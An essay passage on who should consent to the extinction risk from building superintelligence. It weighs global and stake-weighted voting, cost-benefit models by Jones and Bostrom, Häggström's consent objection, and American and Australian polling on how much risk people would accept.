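This principle fits ordinary elections well, but it leaves most of the world out of decisions about AI. If Congress passes a law that lets American companies build superintelligence, that law doesn't bind a farmer in Malawi, so the principle gives him no say in it, even though superintelligence could kill him and everyone he knows. The principle also gives him no say in a company's decision to train a model, because that decision isn't a law and binds nobody outside the company.

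Its supporters could reply that a superintelligence with power over everyone would make us all its subjects. This reply would cover a future in which machines rule people, but not one in which they kill everyone without ever giving them orders.

In practice the principle covers more people than it seems to. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states claim the right to punish foreigners for crimes committed abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. The principle would therefore give many foreigners a vote, at least on those laws. The results for AI would be strange. If the United States made it a crime for anyone anywhere to steal an American model, the farmer could claim a vote on the penalty, but still not on whether a company may build the model.

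Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes a further option, the affinity principle, which gives a say to people who share a nationality or culture. Goodin considers why electorates are mostly territorial, and argues that living close together used to be a good sign that people would affect one another often, deeply and in many ways. It is now a much worse sign. People who live next to a data centre hear much more of its noise, but living there doesn't change their risk of being killed by a superintelligence.

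### Votes in proportion to stakes

About 4% of humanity lives in the United States and about 17% in China. If Americans alone decide whether to allow a model, 96% of the people it might kill have no vote. If the two countries decide together, 79% still have none.

Counting everyone equally may also seem unfair, since some people have more to gain or lose. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would, like Varelius, give people power in proportion to their stakes. They measure stakes by how much a decision affects people's well-being, so feeling strongly or owning a lot of shares isn't enough for extra votes. Where stakes are roughly equal, as they think they are in a national election, everyone gets an equal vote.

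They also prove a theorem about choices between two options. Suppose each person's vote has a weight equal to the difference between what the two options are worth to her, and everyone votes for her own interests. One option then beats the other exactly when the gains to those who prefer it add up to more than the losses to everyone else. The weighted vote therefore always picks the option with the higher total, and since totals can't go round in a circle, neither can the majorities. (Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow gains to badly off people to count for more in the total.)

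There are at least two ways to measure a person's stake in a gamble. Tännsjö suggests using the gap between her best and worst possible outcomes. A measure based on the theorem would compare what the options are worth to her on average. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live and a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone now. Success would add ten years to each life in the United States and China, but only one year elsewhere. By Tännsjö's measure, an American's stake is 50 years and a Malawian's is 41. On average, the American gains 5 years and the Malawian loses 3.1.

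| | Share of humanity | Share of votes, using best and worst outcomes | Share of votes, using averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 21% | 24% | 30% |
| Everywhere else | 79% | 76% | 70% |

If people vote for whatever gives them the highest life expectancy, the project fails on either measure. But if success would add 18 years to lives in the two countries, those countries would win the vote that uses averages, and the other four-fifths of humanity would bear a risk they had voted against.

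Another odd result of using averages is that someone who would gain about 4.4 extra years from success would have no vote on a project that might kill her, because her gain would cancel out her risk. Officials would also have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe before they could hand out any votes. Once they had calculated everyone's average gain or loss, they would already know how each person would vote if she followed her interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny that measuring stakes makes voting pointless, because we often know how much an issue matters to people without knowing which side they are on, but here the same calculation would reveal both.

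Tännsjö's measure avoids these problems because it doesn't need a probability. Like Varelius's proposal, it gives everyone in the world a nearly equal vote when the risk is extinction. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle "cries out" for some kind of world government, since so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

Votes should be much less equal for harms short of extinction. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose his job to a model built in California, while a farmer in Malawi keeps his. One decision that regulators might make democratically, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), is whether AI agents may replace human workers. The call-centre worker should have more say than the farmer in that decision, but not in decisions about the risk of extinction.

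Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend proportional voting against the worry that it would favour the rich, who could claim a large stake in almost anything. They reply that a large sum of money may matter very little to a billionaire, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. An investor with a billion dollars in an AI company would therefore have a bigger stake than the farmer, but far less than a million times bigger.

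Angell and Huseby also reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. This would penalise people with many problems. A woman in Bangladesh might have to use most of her votes on floods and factory safety, leaving few for AI, while a comfortable retired banker in Zurich could use nearly all of his on AI. Angell and Huseby would instead weight each person's vote on a decision only by how much that decision affects them.

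### Children and people not yet born

Roughly three in ten people are under 18, and a vote of all the world's adults would leave them out. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think trustees should receive the share of power that belongs to people who can't represent themselves. For major political issues, they would spread the children's share over the whole electorate rather than give it to parents, who may know best what their children need now but have no special insight into their long-term political interests.

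The all-affected principle is harder to apply to people who don't exist yet. If it includes them, it seems to demand the impossible, because they can't take part in decisions we make now. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would again trust the whole electorate to look after their interests. Other philosophers have suggested reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Tännsjö replies that nobody needs to represent people in the distant future because, strictly speaking, our political decisions don't affect them.

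His argument relies on the fact that large decisions change who is born. If a government adopts a different economic policy, people take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times. Derek Parfit thought that after three centuries, the community might include nobody who would have been born under both policies. A person born in 2400 therefore can't complain that our policy made her worse off, as long as her life is worth living, because she wouldn't have existed under any other policy. People who are never born can't complain either, since they don't exist.

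An AI project would change who is born at least as much as an economic policy would. If it succeeds, the people alive in 2400 will owe their existence to it, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be alive then. On Tännsjö's view, neither outcome makes anyone in the distant future worse off, though extinction may still be bad for other reasons.

Many people find this hard to accept, especially if the project leads to a world of misery. Tännsjö agrees that someone whose life was worse than nothing would have reason to protest, but finds it hard to see how we affected her, since she would otherwise never have existed. He also thinks it may be wrong to leave dangerous waste for future generations, even if doing so wrongs nobody in particular.

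Even if we count future people as affected, appointing representatives for them is problematic. Tännsjö imagines two policies, one leading to ten billion very happy people and the other to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If the representatives speak only for the people who will actually exist, they will approve of whichever policy we choose. If they speak for everyone who might exist, and each possible person has one vote, the eleven billion win. Giving people votes in proportion to their stake would fix this case, but the happy people would lose again if there were enough people with barely worthwhile lives.

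Tännsjö concludes that voters should stop trying to represent future people and instead try to work out what would be right. Lagerspetz is more sympathetic to having someone speak for the unborn. He doesn't think they have a right to a spokesman, since they can't authorise one, but he allows that having one might improve decisions. A spokesman could remind a parliament how much it might destroy, as long as nobody claimed that he conveyed future people's consent.

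Tännsjö's argument is also much weaker for the near future. A child conceived next week will probably exist whatever a company decides about its next model, so the decision can affect her. If a catastrophe comes within a decade or two, nearly everyone it kills will be someone who is alive now or would have been born anyway.

The literature on the boundary problem also considers whether AI systems could have a claim to a say. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg discuss this in an essay in the collection *The Boundary Problem*. *Democratic inclusion of AI*, a set of course notes on their work, explains that an AI system would qualify if political decisions affected or bound it in a relevant way. That might one day give an existing system a voice in whether people switch it off, but an unbuilt system has no more claim to vote on its own creation than a merely possible child does.

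### Could it work?

A worldwide vote would be difficult to run, but not impossible, which is the usual objection to it. India's 2024 general election drew about 640 million voters, and a vote of all the world's adults would be roughly nine times as large. It would be needed only for questions that concern everyone, not for every new model. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren responds to the more general objection that the principle is unworkable by pointing out that we already use it widely, though implicitly and unevenly. For example, parents have more influence over their children's school than other residents of the town do.

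Letting governments vote on behalf of their people would be cheaper than asking everyone directly, but many governments don't represent their people. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes depended on population, the Chinese government would cast 17% of them without ever having faced a competitive national election. But excluding undemocratic governments would leave people who have no say at home without one internationally too. A global citizens' assembly chosen by lot could bypass governments, though members from a police state might be afraid to say what they think.

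The farmer in Malawi might also doubt that his vote was worth much, since he couldn't block the result alone and would be one of nearly six billion voters. But a worldwide vote would at least force a company to persuade people like him. At present, it can carry on even if it fails to persuade people anywhere outside the United States. A company that lost the vote might still carry on if its government supported it, and other countries might then be tempted to send soldiers, as in Stephenson's novel.

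People can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray also count the right to speak at a public meeting as a say, along with rules that oblige decision-makers to review how their plans would affect outsiders. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering, go further. Under them, according to Wong, researchers should notify and consult the people affected wherever possible, and ideally obtain their informed consent beforehand. AI companies could notify other governments before training a more dangerous model, and publish their answers to any objections. That would be much better than saying nothing, but a company could still ignore everyone it consulted.

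Goodin's fallback is to let outsiders claim compensation under international law. This might help the call-centre worker in Manila, but it could not remedy extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, states owe the farmer protection even if his own government never raises the matter. But a foreign state could fulfil that duty and still decide, without asking him, how much risk was acceptable.

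*Democratic AI is Possible* suggests a narrower role for the public. It considers some company decisions candidates for democratic control, including what safety thresholds an increasingly capable model must meet before release. It doesn't say that the whole world should make that decision. But the case for a worldwide vote is stronger for the highest acceptable risk of extinction than for most questions, since everyone's life depends on the answer and people wouldn't have to vote again for each new model.

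## Can expected benefits justify the risk without consent?

Governments build motorways knowing that some people will die on them, and they don't ask every future driver for permission. They use aggregative cost-benefit analysis, which means adding up everyone's expected gains and losses and going ahead if the gains are larger. If this method can justify frontier AI, a company doesn't need anyone's consent to build it as long as the expected benefit is large enough.

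### Adding up gains and losses

Analysts handle uncertainty by calculating an expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A project with a 90% chance of gaining $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million has an expected value of $40 million, so by this method it is worth doing.

Most projects leave some people worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a project if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a new airport is worth $50 million to travellers and costs its neighbours $30 million in noise and lost sleep. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the travellers could pay the neighbours $30 million for their consent and still be $20 million better off. The test doesn't require the travellers to actually pay the neighbours or get their consent.

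To include deaths in the total, analysts put a price on them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more, according to the economist Charles Jones. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he calculates that at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country produces per person in a year.

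The $10 million figure comes from small risks, so it doesn't mean that people would agree to die for that sum. Someone who takes $100 to accept a tiny risk may refuse any amount to accept a large one. The figure also depends on income. A farmer in Malawi can't pay $100,000 to avoid a risk, however large, so an analyst who values lives by what people would pay will put his at a small fraction of an American's.

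### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Häggström multiplies this by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If each death is valued at $10 million, the model would have to be worth more than $80 billion to pass a cost-benefit test. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, which at the same value would cost about 70 years of the world's output.

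The total grows much larger if it includes people who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) of them. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Häggström distrusts this kind of sum when the probability is tiny. Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet, and philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with his argument. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies, imply trillions of expected deaths from a 10⁻³⁰ chance of global catastrophe. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off such a catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in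 Sarajevo did in 1914, so anyone who took the sum literally could never leave the house. He therefore gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight, but won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone. He also considers discussing future people an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030.

His caution about tiny probabilities doesn't help a company whose risk is 10%, because ordinary expected-value reasoning applies to a probability that large.

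### A limit for each release

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson gives 2% as his "Faust parameter", the highest risk he would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Many other people would accept far less risk for that, and some would accept more for a cure for their child.

The limit on acceptable risk doesn't depend on how large anyone estimates the risk to be. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In a post about the book with the same title, Aaronson admits that he failed to see as far ahead as they did and says he should update his views. He could raise his estimate of the danger to 50% and still hold that 2% is the most anyone should accept.

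If a 2% limit applied separately to each new model, humanity would have only about a 49% chance (0.98³⁵) of surviving 35 releases. Keeping the total risk to 2% would mean limiting the risk from each release to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't prevent risks from piling up in this way. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction but otherwise makes everyone's life 3% better. Every release passes, because 1.03 × 0.98 is slightly more than 1. After 35 releases, life would be 2.8 times as good for any survivors, but there would be only a 49% chance that anyone had survived. The expected value would still be about 1.4 times today's, so an analyst who adds up expected gains would approve the whole series despite a 51% chance of extinction.

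### How much growth is worth the risk?

Expected value depends on how much people would benefit from becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and works out how long people should keep it running. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep the AI running. As they get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. When it reaches ten times consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and they should stop.

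How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, they should run it for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. If the benefit shrinks faster, they might stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction to become 57% richer.

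Jones says that he made up the 1% annual risk. If the risk is 2%, the expected cost is 12% of consumption instead of 6%, which is more than the 10% gain. Even with logarithmic utility, people should then never turn the AI on, rather than run it for 40 years.

In another version, society takes a single gamble when it adopts the technology. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting for different benefits.

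| How quickly extra money loses its value | 10% annual growth | Infinite wealth | 10% annual growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, money can't raise well-being above a fixed limit, so infinite wealth is worth only slightly more than fast growth, and neither justifies much risk. Halving the death rate matters much more, because it would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People don't tire of extra years as quickly as extra money, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on medical progress. An AI company that expects to make people richer, but not to keep them alive much longer, would have trouble justifying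 even a 5% risk.

Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think the chance of extinction is worse. He also points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people because they gain more from growth.

The same method can justify spending large sums on safety. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. He finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every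 year for the decade.

That figure depends on guesses about how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or the spending achieved little. None of these figures counts future generations. A company that uses expected benefits to justify its risk can't reject the same method when it supports spending on safety.

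### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical argument furthest. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, since we all die of something. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the danger adds up. An operation could kill her at once or give her many more years in better health.

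His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy rises when

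(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − *x* must be more than about 0.03, so *x* must be below 97%.

The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, (1 − *x*) × 60 would have to exceed 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. By the same rule, Aaronson's 2% limit would be right if success added about ten months.

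Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. He assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. If the risk starts at 10% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by one percentage point. But 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit, so launching at once is better in his model. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, which outweighs the deaths. Under his formula, the best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk is still 19%.

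Slow progress in reducing the risk can favor launching sooner. If a 50% risk falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, waiting achieves so little that, under the formula, the best time to launch is now. Fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes small. If the risk halves every year, the best time to launch is in just under four years.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, rather than the model's 2.5%. Most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. At the actual death rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if the risk started at 10% and fell by a tenth each year, because the risk would fall by one percentage point while 0.8% of people died. The model's result that launching at once is best would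 be wrong in this case.

Bostrom then allows for impatience. People who care less about distant years should usually wait longer, since most of the 1,400 years are far away. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the nine-year wait becomes eleven. But if life after superintelligence would be both longer and twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the wait to under seven years, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

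Bostrom also allows for caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that later years are worth less to them than earlier ones. With the typical figure he takes from health economics, the 97% limit in the simple model would fall to about 93%, and the 33% limit to about 26%. This adjustment is much smaller than those Jones makes for money. If people also placed no value on extra years beyond the first 80, the 97% limit would fall to 50%.

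Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time needed to build the technology from a pause before using it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, so he often favours building quickly and then pausing for a few months or years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or could become a permanent ban.

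Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, and 97% is the risk at which launching stops raising their average life expectancy. He doesn't present any of these limits as policy or claim that anyone should accept a risk that high.

### Who gains from haste?

The best time to launch varies from person to person. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and everyone would live 1,400 years if the launch succeeded. Under Bostrom's formula, a student who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about 13 years. A woman with motor neurone disease who expects to live two more years should want an immediate launch, since she would almost certainly be dead by the student's preferred date.

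Bostrom thinks that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. If a government gives extra weight to the interests of the badly off, as many philosophers recommend, it should launch superintelligence sooner. He considers the objection that people who reach 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer, which would favour the young. He answers that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

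But people who would benefit from getting transformative AI sooner may not want it sooner. Bostrom accepts that people may disagree with him about the risk, and that an old man may prefer a later date for the sake of a grandchild. It would be strange to speed up development on behalf of the world's poor without finding out whether they want that.

### A patient nobody asked

Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and thinks the omission suggests a shockingly elitist mindset. The surgery analogy makes the omission hard to ignore, because a patient with heart disease decides for herself whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient against her will would commit a crime, even if he had correctly calculated that she would live longer.

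Bostrom could reply that he has only estimated the chances with and without the operation, as a cardiologist does before talking to the patient. That would be fair, since his paper disclaims any policy recommendation. But Häggström holds him responsible for which calculation he chose to publish first, and dreads policymakers taking the numbers literally. The estimates are still useful to people who are trying to decide, but they can't replace the decision.

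Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live instead of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95% risk of dying in 2030, or even a 1% risk, for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks they would find the question absurd. A defender of Bostrom's approach could reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, but informed consent exists to prevent this kind of paternalism.

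People also care about what happens to others. Bostrom argues that this makes little difference, because grandparents who want a delay for the sake of the young are balanced by young people who want haste for the sake of the old. His answer covers only concern for people already alive. Häggström wants humanity to continue after his death, a wish the models leave out, and including it could change the result completely. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes extinction less likely.

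Counting everyone who might ever exist also has dangers. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. On this view, it might be best for AI systems to replace us if they could feel and could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can. He cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that discusses giving such beings 99.99% of all resources and leaving humans the rest. Hendrycks believes that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and that some might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful machines. Since most of the public rejects this view, he calls its influence on AI "profoundly undemocratic".

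His evidence about what these people would do is weak. It includes one researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior, and a list of who has lived with or married whom. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His criticism also does not apply to Bostrom's 2026 models, which count only living humans.

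Hendrycks does, however, identify a choice that someone has to make before anyone can calculate the total benefit, which is who counts. Counting only people alive today tends to favour haste, while counting all future humans tends to favour waiting. If happy machines count as well, an outcome in which they replace us could be considered a success. Most people would want some influence over whether they are included.

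### Averages, payments and guesses

Average life expectancy can rise even if most people die. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that superintelligence kills. Suppose that launching it would certainly kill 96% of people and give everyone else a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would pass his simplest test, but almost everyone would call it mass murder. A 96% chance of extinction would at least give everyone the same odds, but it would be worse in another way, because nobody would survive to have children and rebuild.

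The simple model also assumes that everyone would get the extra years. If only one person in ten could afford the treatment, and everyone else still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The limit would then be 77%, even though nine people in ten would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years. The Kaldor-Hicks test wouldn't require the people who gained to compensate the others, even though they could afford to.

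When the risk is extinction, the winners couldn't compensate the losers even in principle, because no future would contain both groups. An analyst can still estimate whether people would accept the gamble before knowing its outcome, but then she is guessing at their consent.

Anyone weighing the expected benefits against the risk would have to guess the probabilities. For a 50% risk, Bostrom advises launching now if safety research cuts the risk by 1% a year, but waiting almost nine years if it cuts the risk by 5% a year. Nobody can measure that difference, so a company that chose its own estimates could get almost any answer it wanted.

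Bostrom's best response is to let the launch date depend on safety tests. In his model, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a given test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% chance fails it 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, because it keeps failing, but he admits they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Both risks are far above Aaronson's limit of 2%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

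### The people who die waiting

The best argument for going ahead without consent is that people who never agreed to wait would also die during a delay. If superintelligence could prevent every death, each year of delay would mean 62 million preventable deaths. A 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide in 13 years. A government that banned the technology would not have asked the woman with motor neurone disease whether she consented to die so that her neighbours could be safer. If people will die without their consent whichever option we choose, the lack of consent alone can't settle the matter.

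The figure of 62 million is an upper limit on the deaths that a year's delay could cause. New treatments need trials, and then time to reach people in poor countries. Ordinary research and less dangerous AI systems could also prevent some of those deaths during a pause. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing from another source could justify a much longer wait.

Letting someone die of a disease is also morally different from endangering other people to save her. A dying patient may volunteer for a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her, but if it had a 10% chance of killing everyone on the ward, she would need the others' consent, even if the drug were her only hope. If they refused, they would be letting her die of the disease, which is not the same as killing her.

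Bostrom would say that everyone on the ward is dying, some more slowly than others, and that the drug might cure them all. That makes the case for using it much stronger, but if the patients were awake, a decent doctor would still ask each of them first. She could skip this only if there were no time, and with superintelligence there is time, because companies are still trying to build it. People could vote while that work continues, or during the pause Bostrom recommends before anyone uses the finished system, so asking them need not delay a cure. If people voted to wait, many might die, but those who expected to die waiting would have had a chance to vote against it.

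## What do people say when they are asked?

Nobody has held a public vote on superintelligence, but pollsters have asked thousands of people, most of them American, about it. Their answers are the best available evidence of whether people would agree to the risk if a company asked them.

### Now, later or never

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is one of the most detailed polls. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics see extreme risks. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only once developers had confirmed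 that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous.

In late September 2026 the same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The earlier figure of 64% opposition came from a different question put to a different group, so the two results don't show that opposition has fallen.

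Other pollsters ask about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24–28 September 2026, in which 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, while 8% of adults said too slowly. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that about eight in ten adults in the same poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another poll from that month, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

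The Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the next summer. It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI had improved greatly in between. Gallup (2026) found a more recent change in attitudes to AI, which had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

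People's answers also depend on what else they can choose. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters in the United States chose between policies for advanced AI, two at a time.

| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | 21% | 13% |
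| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Standards beat both alternatives, so there is no voting cycle. But pollsters could have reported that most Americans want to stop if they had asked only the third question, or that most want to carry on if they had asked only the second.

The standards were popular partly because they would require companies to build in guardrails that prevented AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a superintelligent system. If it proves impossible, voters must choose between a ban and no regulation, and the ban won that choice easily when people were asked.

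In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48% must therefore have both supported that condition and preferred standards to a temporary ban. These respondents may have wanted AI to improve to human level and then stop, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded prudent.

### Whom people trust

Bryson Gillette also asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Politicians were trusted little more than companies. In Labow's report, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Experts seem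 to share these doubts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts and a public consultation, found support for the view that neither AI companies nor governments should set safety thresholds alone.

The public would most like an international scientific organisation to decide, but no such organisation has the power to stop a company from training a model. People may also trust scientists only to measure the danger, not to decide how much of it is acceptable.

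### How much risk would people accept?

Pollsters seldom ask people for their acceptable-risk limit, but a survey of 933 Australians comes close. The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The median limit for this bargain is at most about 1%, half of Aaronson's limit. A single threshold doesn't show how widely people differ, because the half who refused may include some who would accept a 0.9% risk and others who would accept no risk at all.

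In Bostrom's simplest model, the 20 extra years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%. The Australians were also offered a solution to climate change, and half still refused a 1% risk. They may care about things the model leaves out, such as whether humanity continues after they die, or they may have reacted to the word "catastrophe" without weighing the numbers.

Two of the survey's results suggest that many people didn't weigh their answers. Noetel also reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high, yet if everyone who didn't refuse it accepted it, at least 44% of the sample gave both answers. Some may have accepted the higher risk because it came with the prospect of solving climate change, which flying doesn't offer.

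The survey also found that four in five people would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. At the current death rate, about 8% of people would die during those ten years. That is more than the 4.5 percentage points of risk removed, so the delay would fail Bostrom's test if AI could prevent every death. A majority would even support waiting 50 years, by which time most of today's adults would be dead. Many people seem willing to give up AI's benefits for themselves to make the future safer for others, though they might answer differently if the question mentioned a woman with motor neurone disease who would die waiting.

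*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. It calls for public deliberation to set them. In its examples, which include medical triage and collision avoidance, regulators could tighten a limit that turned out to be too loose, but they would have to get a limit on extinction risk right the first time.

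### How much the wording matters

Some early polls show how easily the answers can change. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults about a pause on some AI research. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour. One version of its question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour.

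The gap was much wider on whether AI would do more good than harm. Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected more good, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people, and the two pollsters also offered different answer options.

Answers given as probabilities are even harder to interpret. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. Two months earlier, when people could answer in words, an estimated 66% had called extinction "not at all likely", though over a shorter period. Someone who answers 15% may mean only that extinction could happen. A ballot on whether to accept a 15% risk would treat such answers as far more precise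 than they are.

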